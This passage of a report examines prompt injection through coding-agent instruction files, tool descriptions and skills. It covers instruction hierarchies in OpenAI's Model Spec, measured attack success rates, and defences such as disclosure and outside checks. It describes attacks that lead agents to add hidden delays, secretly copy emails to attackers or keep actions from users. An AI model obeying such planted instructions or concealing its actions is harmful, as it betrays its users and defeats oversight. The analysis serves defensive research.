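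Renewed approval reduces the reading but can cause frequent interruptions. Suppose a programmer uses 100 tools and each description changes once every two months. The software would ask for approval once or twice a day. If one change in 1,000 were hostile, the programmer would approve harmless changes for more than a year and a half, on average, before encountering a hostile one. By then they would probably be clicking "approve" without looking. These rates are invented, but the same problem makes most alarms from marketplace scanners false.

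The closest measurements come from code review. Rahman and colleagues found that reviewers pay less attention as the number of files grows. They also found that files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, so even visible review activity is weak evidence of careful reading.

Agent software can make better use of reviewers' limited attention. It can show only the changed lines, mark invisible characters, and never cut off the end of the text. A company can have one qualified person approve a text for everybody and let its agents load only the version whose hash matches the approved one. The software could also ask for approval only when a change adds a permission or a new destination, but a program would have to sort the changes, and it might well let through a disguised attack like those in MCPTox.

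### Official guidance

Standards and security bodies have begun to cover agents, although much of their guidance is about AI in general. Madatha reviews documents from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice for software developers, and from NIST, the US standards agency. The table compares these documents with official texts from earlier sections.

| Document | What it covers | Who has to follow it |
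|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Prompt injection, agents with too much power, supply-chain weaknesses | Nobody |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and Generative AI Profile | Human oversight and mapping of risks | Nobody |
| NIST preliminary Cyber AI Profile | Cybersecurity risks of AI, including agents | Nobody |
| US National Security Agency's guidance on MCP | Careful implementation, clearer specifications, better validation tools | Advisory |
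| UK National Cyber Security Centre's article on prompt injection | Why developers may never eliminate it | Advisory |
| MCP specification | Distrust of tool annotations from servers that aren't trusted | Software that conforms to the standard |
| US budget office's memo on AI purchases | What agencies request from vendors | Federal agencies |

NIST's first two documents predate the widespread use of coding agents. In February 2026, NIST launched an initiative on standards for agents' identity, permissions, monitoring and ability to work together.

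Two of the items have binding rules, but both rules are narrow. The MCP rule covers only annotations, and the budget office's memo allows agencies to request system prompts but does not require them to.

Madatha cites the advice in the NIST and OWASP documents but reports no trial of whether it works. The British article bases its argument on how language models process text. Independent researchers ran the small tests of enforced permissions and server-side checks, and the only test that measured attacks on a working agent had mixed results.

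## What models could do when they meet unreviewed instructions

Reviewers and approval dialogs cover only part of the text that reaches an agent. The model receives all of it, including lines no person has read, so developers can also train it to handle those lines more carefully. This is difficult because most of those lines are legitimate, and their authors need the model to follow them.

### How developers train models to rank their sources

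OpenAI trains its models to prioritise instructions from the system, then the developer, then the user, then tools. The training uses tasks in which instructions from different sources conflict. For example, a user might ask for a summary of an email that contains an order to forward it to a stranger. The model should only write the summary. OpenAI found that this training made models more resistant to prompt injection in tool output and more responsive to safety rules in system prompts.

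The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, has a more detailed ranking, with six levels of authority in the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025). The last column of the table adds where machine-facing text would fall.

| Level | Source | Machine-facing text at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec | None |
| System | OpenAI's other rules and its system messages | OpenAI's own system prompts; some tool descriptions |
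| Developer | The business that built the application | That business's system prompt; other tool descriptions |
| User | The person using the product | In Codex, the AGENTS.md file loaded at the start |
| Guideline | Defaults that context can override | None |
| No authority | Tool output, quoted text, images | Web pages and files the agent opens |

To apply the ranking, the model gathers the instructions that appear as plain text in system, developer and user messages. It drops any that conflict with a higher-ranking instruction, have been replaced by a later message at the same level, or look like a mistake. Instructions in any other content count as information unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them authority.

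An AGENTS.md file that Codex loads at the start of a session has the user's authority. If the user's typed request contradicts the file, the request takes precedence because it comes later. This gives users limited protection, because a malicious instruction in the file rarely contradicts the request and usually concerns something the user never mentioned, such as an extra package to install.

If the agent instead opens the same file with its file-reading tool, the text is tool output and has no authority of its own. Applied strictly, this rule would stop an agent from following the setup steps in a project's README. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an exception, added in October 2025, that lets a model give relevant tool output implicit authority if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. The exception is sensible, but it depends on the model's judgement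 of what the user would want, and a well-disguised attack is designed to mislead it.

Under the Spec, tool descriptions rank high because they reach the model in a system or developer message. Unless the agent software marks them as untrusted, text from a stranger's server could formally outrank the user's request. Models may not behave this way in practice. Xu and Wu cite an experiment in which coding agents followed rules in project files over rules in tool descriptions.

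OpenAI published the current version of the Spec on October 29, 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, presents it as guidance for models that increasingly have to use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. Manipulation by third parties is now one of three named sources of risk.

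Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI had moved the rule on controlling side effects from root level, where nobody could override it, to user level. On a literal reading, a line in AGENTS.md now has the authority to turn the rule off, because Codex delivers the file as a user message. Mowshowitz regrets the move but reports a Claude model's opinion that it changes little, given what users could already do.

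According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection of the Model Spec explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want. That makes the accuracy of saved memories more important, and Microsoft has already found companies trying to plant memories that favour them.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is less rule-based. It contains a few absolute prohibitions but mostly sets out what the model should weigh when making a judgement. It names three "principals" whose wishes Claude should take into account: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users. The author of a web page is none of these. A CLAUDE.md file is harder to classify, because its author may be the user, the user's employer or a stranger whose repository the user has downloaded.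 Claude Code puts the user's own CLAUDE.md file and the project's in the same message.

These documents describe how models are meant to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's released models do not yet fully match the Spec. Training can lag behind a new version of the Spec, accidentally teach the wrong behaviour or fail to prepare a model for unusual situations. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

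### Why a model can't treat every file as mere information

Models could give instruction files no more authority than a web page, but the files would then lose most of their value. Teams write many rules because an agent would otherwise do something else, such as run a test suite that takes 20 minutes. A model that followed only the rules that matched what it would have done anyway would ignore the ones the team needed most.

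A model usually can't judge an instruction by the reason for it, since most instructions come without one. "Run the short tests first" and "install this package first" look alike, and both could be legitimate. Whether the package is safe depends on facts the instruction doesn't include.

It would be more practical for models to follow such files by default but take more care with certain kinds of instruction. They could do this in five ways.

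### Telling the user about unseen instructions

A model could alert the user when an instruction they probably haven't seen affects the work. It can't check what the user has read, but an instruction is more likely to be unseen if it came from a file or a tool description, if the request doesn't imply it, or if it is in characters that people can't see. In NVIDIA's demonstration, the model could have usefully reported that a newly created AGENTS.md contained an instruction to add a five-minute delay.

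Current models can report at least some unreviewed instructions. In the stale-file experiment by Xu and Wu, Claude Code almost always mentioned the conflict unprompted, whereas Codex CLI rarely did. The instructions were outdated but visible and harmless, so the result doesn't show that the models would report hostile or hidden ones. *Reverse CAPTCHA* measured whether models followed invisible text, not whether they reported it.

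The timing of a warning also matters. A remark in the final reply, like Claude Code's, still lets a programmer replace print with logging, but a warning given after an agent has emailed a customer list to a stranger can only help limit the damage.

A model's report may also leave things out. The system prompts in *Value Leakage* changed Claude's answers but did not make its reasoning more open. An instruction may therefore have had an effect even if the report doesn't mention it.

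The reports would have to be selective, because a model that listed every rule it had followed would more or less reproduce the instruction file. It could instead report only the instructions that changed the result in a way the request did not imply.

Disclosure can also work against people who have a right to set rules. If an agent told a contributor about NetworkManager's marker word, the contributor could delete it, although someone who reads the agent's messages closely enough to do so is not quite the kind of person the maintainers were trying to catch.

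### Refusing to hide things from the user

An instruction such as "do not mention this to the user" is easier to recognise than most hostile text. A model could refuse to follow it and tell the user about it. This would have exposed the email skill that secretly added an attacker's address to outgoing messages.

Refusing every instruction to keep something confidential would go too far, because some confidentiality is legitimate. A business may want to keep its system prompt private, and a tutoring app may need to withhold the answer to an exercise until the student has tried it. The model would have to distinguish withholding information that belongs to somebody else from hiding what it has done with the user's files, money or messages.

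The current Model Spec supports such a distinction in general terms. According to Mowshowitz, it requires the model to support human oversight, make its actions legible and flag any evidence that someone has compromised that oversight. An order to hide an action is hard to reconcile with those duties.

Agents have previously obeyed instructions to keep a secret, as Cursor did in Pillar Security's demonstration, although that is weak evidence of how newer models would behave. Even a model that always refused such instructions would catch only some attacks, because most of the malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed didn't contain any.

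### Checking statements against the code

Some lines in an instruction file are descriptions rather than rules, and a model can check many of them. Xu and Wu recommend training models to tell the two apart. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, and the model should follow it. "We use print for progress messages" describes the code, so the model should check that it's true before relying on it.

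Their experiment suggests that the checking need not add much work. Agents used slightly fewer tool calls and less time with the added sentence that gave existing code precedence than without it. An agent adding a feature usually has to read the neighbouring code anyway.

The method works only where the code contains the answer. It can show whether a project has switched to logging, but not whether a company wants its reports sent to a particular address. It also relies on the code being trustworthy, because in a stranger's repository an attacker could write both the instruction and the code that appears to confirm it.

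### Asking before an irreversible act

Suppose a project's AGENTS.md contains the line "clear the staging database before testing". The team may have written it when the database held only sample data, but the database now holds a colleague's work. The agent could ask the user before clearing it, which would take a few seconds and could save a week's work.

OpenAI already wants its models to limit such damage through considerations such as avoiding irreversible actions where possible and keeping actions in proportion to the goal. The model has to balance these against finishing the task quickly. The same considerations apply wherever an instruction came from. A stricter rule could require the model to ask before taking any irreversible action if the instruction came from a file, a skill or a tool description instead of the user's request.

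Mowshowitz also quotes a root-level rule in the current Spec that requires the model to treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when a task shows signs of being a simulation or a test. Without this rule, a hostile file could get the model to treat a live database as a practice copy by describing it as one. The trick might still work if the model accepts the file's description as an explicit instruction, which would meet the rule's exception.

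Questions are a problem when nobody is there to answer them. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran Claude Code in a mode that allowed no replies. In some runs with Claude Opus 4.7, the model returned a question and wrote no code. An unattended agent could instead skip the risky step, finish what it can and report what it left undone.

### Reviewing a file without following it

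When a user asks an agent to review a proposed AGENTS.md, the agent does not need to follow the new rules. Some reviewing agents follow them anyway because they load the proposed version as their own instructions.

OpenAI's Spec already gives quoted text no authority, so the agent software could load the last accepted version of the file as instructions and give the model the proposed version as quoted text. If the software doesn't do this, a model could treat any file it is asked to review as material to examine rather than instructions to follow, whichever message it arrives in.

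This behaviour has little downside. The project's accepted rules for reviewers stay in force, and a proposed change takes effect only once somebody accepts it. A hostile file could still influence the review in other ways, for example by giving a persuasive but false reason for a dangerous rule.

### How often attacks succeed now

On August 3, 2026, OpenAI added prompt-injection results for GPT-5.6 to the model's system card, or safety report. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into a chat. The attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI uses to attack its other models. Attacks hidden in content that an agent processed succeeded more often. Their average success rates against the three GPT-5.6 models tested were 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.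 TechRepublic doesn't give the number of attempts, so the small differences between the models may not mean much.

The table compares these rates with results from earlier sections.

| Where the hostile text was | Tested by | What they tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chat itself | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0.05% |
| Content that an agent processed | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
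| A web page to summarise | Khodayari and colleagues | 13 models without tools, 5,200 runs | About 1.6% |
| A tool description | Hao and Tan | Four models | 22.6% |
| An AGENTS.md in the working folder | Forever Security | Codex | Over 90% |

The models and attacks differ, so the table can't isolate the effect of location. Still, the rates are highest for the two places where developers intend models to find instructions. Ranking web pages as less trusted doesn't help when the hostile sentence is in AGENTS.md. The low rate for direct attacks also fits this explanation, because a person typing in a chat has a user's authority, but the attack has to override rules that rank higher.

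All of these rates also depend on how good the attacks were. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering (manipulating people with a plausible story) more than simple orders to ignore earlier instructions. A test that mostly uses such orders will therefore make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.6, and their rates may be lower.

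### Why a low rate can still matter

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

p(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the probability that all n attempts fail. With GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.77%, each attempt has a 96.23% chance of failing, so the probability that 50 attempts all fail is 0.9623^50, or about 14.6%. That leaves an 85.4% chance that at least one succeeds.

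| Attempts | At 0.05% per attempt | At 3.77% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 31.9% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 85.4% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 97.9% |

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. Real attempts often break these assumptions. If the 3.77% average came from a few texts that always work and many that never do, repeating one text 50 times would add nothing, and the attacker's overall chance would stay at 3.77%. The models that Ahmed and Abbas tested behaved much like this. However, an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts.

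Only encounters with hostile text count toward n, and most users rarely have them. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on one web page in 124,000. At that rate, an agent that opened 100 randomly chosen pages a day would come across an injection about every three and a half years.

An attacker, by contrast, can reach many people with one text. If a hostile text reached 26,000 agents, as AIR says its test skill did, and each had a 3.77% chance of following it, about 980 would follow it on average. That average holds whether or not the agents act independently, but the actual number could be far from 980 if they all used the same model and reacted in the same way.

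### The price of more cautious models

More cautious models would also interrupt legitimate work. Hostile files are rare, so most of the models' warnings would be false, as most alarms from marketplace scanners are. Users would probably learn to dismiss the warnings.

Suspicion could also make models ignore legitimate rules, which they already do to some extent. McMillan tested a trivial rule in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rule required every new or changed function to begin with the comment "// @tracked". The odds that the agent followed it fell by about 5.6% with each additional function it wrote. The decline was uneven, and much of it came within the first three or four functions. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis and had not set out to test it.

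A user could try to get the behaviours above by writing a rule, such as "tell me about any instruction I have not seen". If compliance with that rule also fades during a session, the warnings will be least reliable in long sessions, which people are least likely to supervise closely. Training the behaviours into the model, or having the agent software repeat the rule, might work better.

McMillan also varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines and the rule's position in a 250-line file. Neither had a detectable effect, although the evidence was weaker for position. A person may well stop reading before line 250, but a hostile instruction there would apparently influence the model almost as much as one near the top.

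### Model behaviour and outside checks

All five behaviours have a weakness that a permission setting does not, because they rely on the model to report or refuse a hostile instruction that is meant to mislead that same model. If the attack works, the model may well not report it, especially if the text also includes an order to keep quiet. The models tested in MCPTox almost never refused.

A check outside the model can work without interpreting the hostile text. TechRepublic recommends that an application's code compare every tool call with what the user is authorised to do, and that a person approve payments, data exports, access changes and anything destructive.

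Somebody has to foresee a danger to write a check for it. A list of approved email addresses won't stop a model from following an outdated rule on how to store amounts of money, or an instruction to add a delay to a program and leave it out of the summary. Human review has gaps too, because the model is the first and often the only reader of some text, such as a description that a server rewrote a minute ago, a web page that the agent opens in the middle of a task, or a file that a website has just saved to the Downloads folder.

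The two kinds of protection are most useful together when they fail for different reasons. If a model followed 3.77% of hostile instructions and an outside check stopped 90% of the resulting actions, about 0.38% would get through. That calculation holds only if the check stops attacks that fool the model as often as it stops others. An approved list may come close to this, because it doesn't depend on how the attack is worded. A second language model asked to look for suspicious text adds less protection, because the text that fooled the first model may fool it too.
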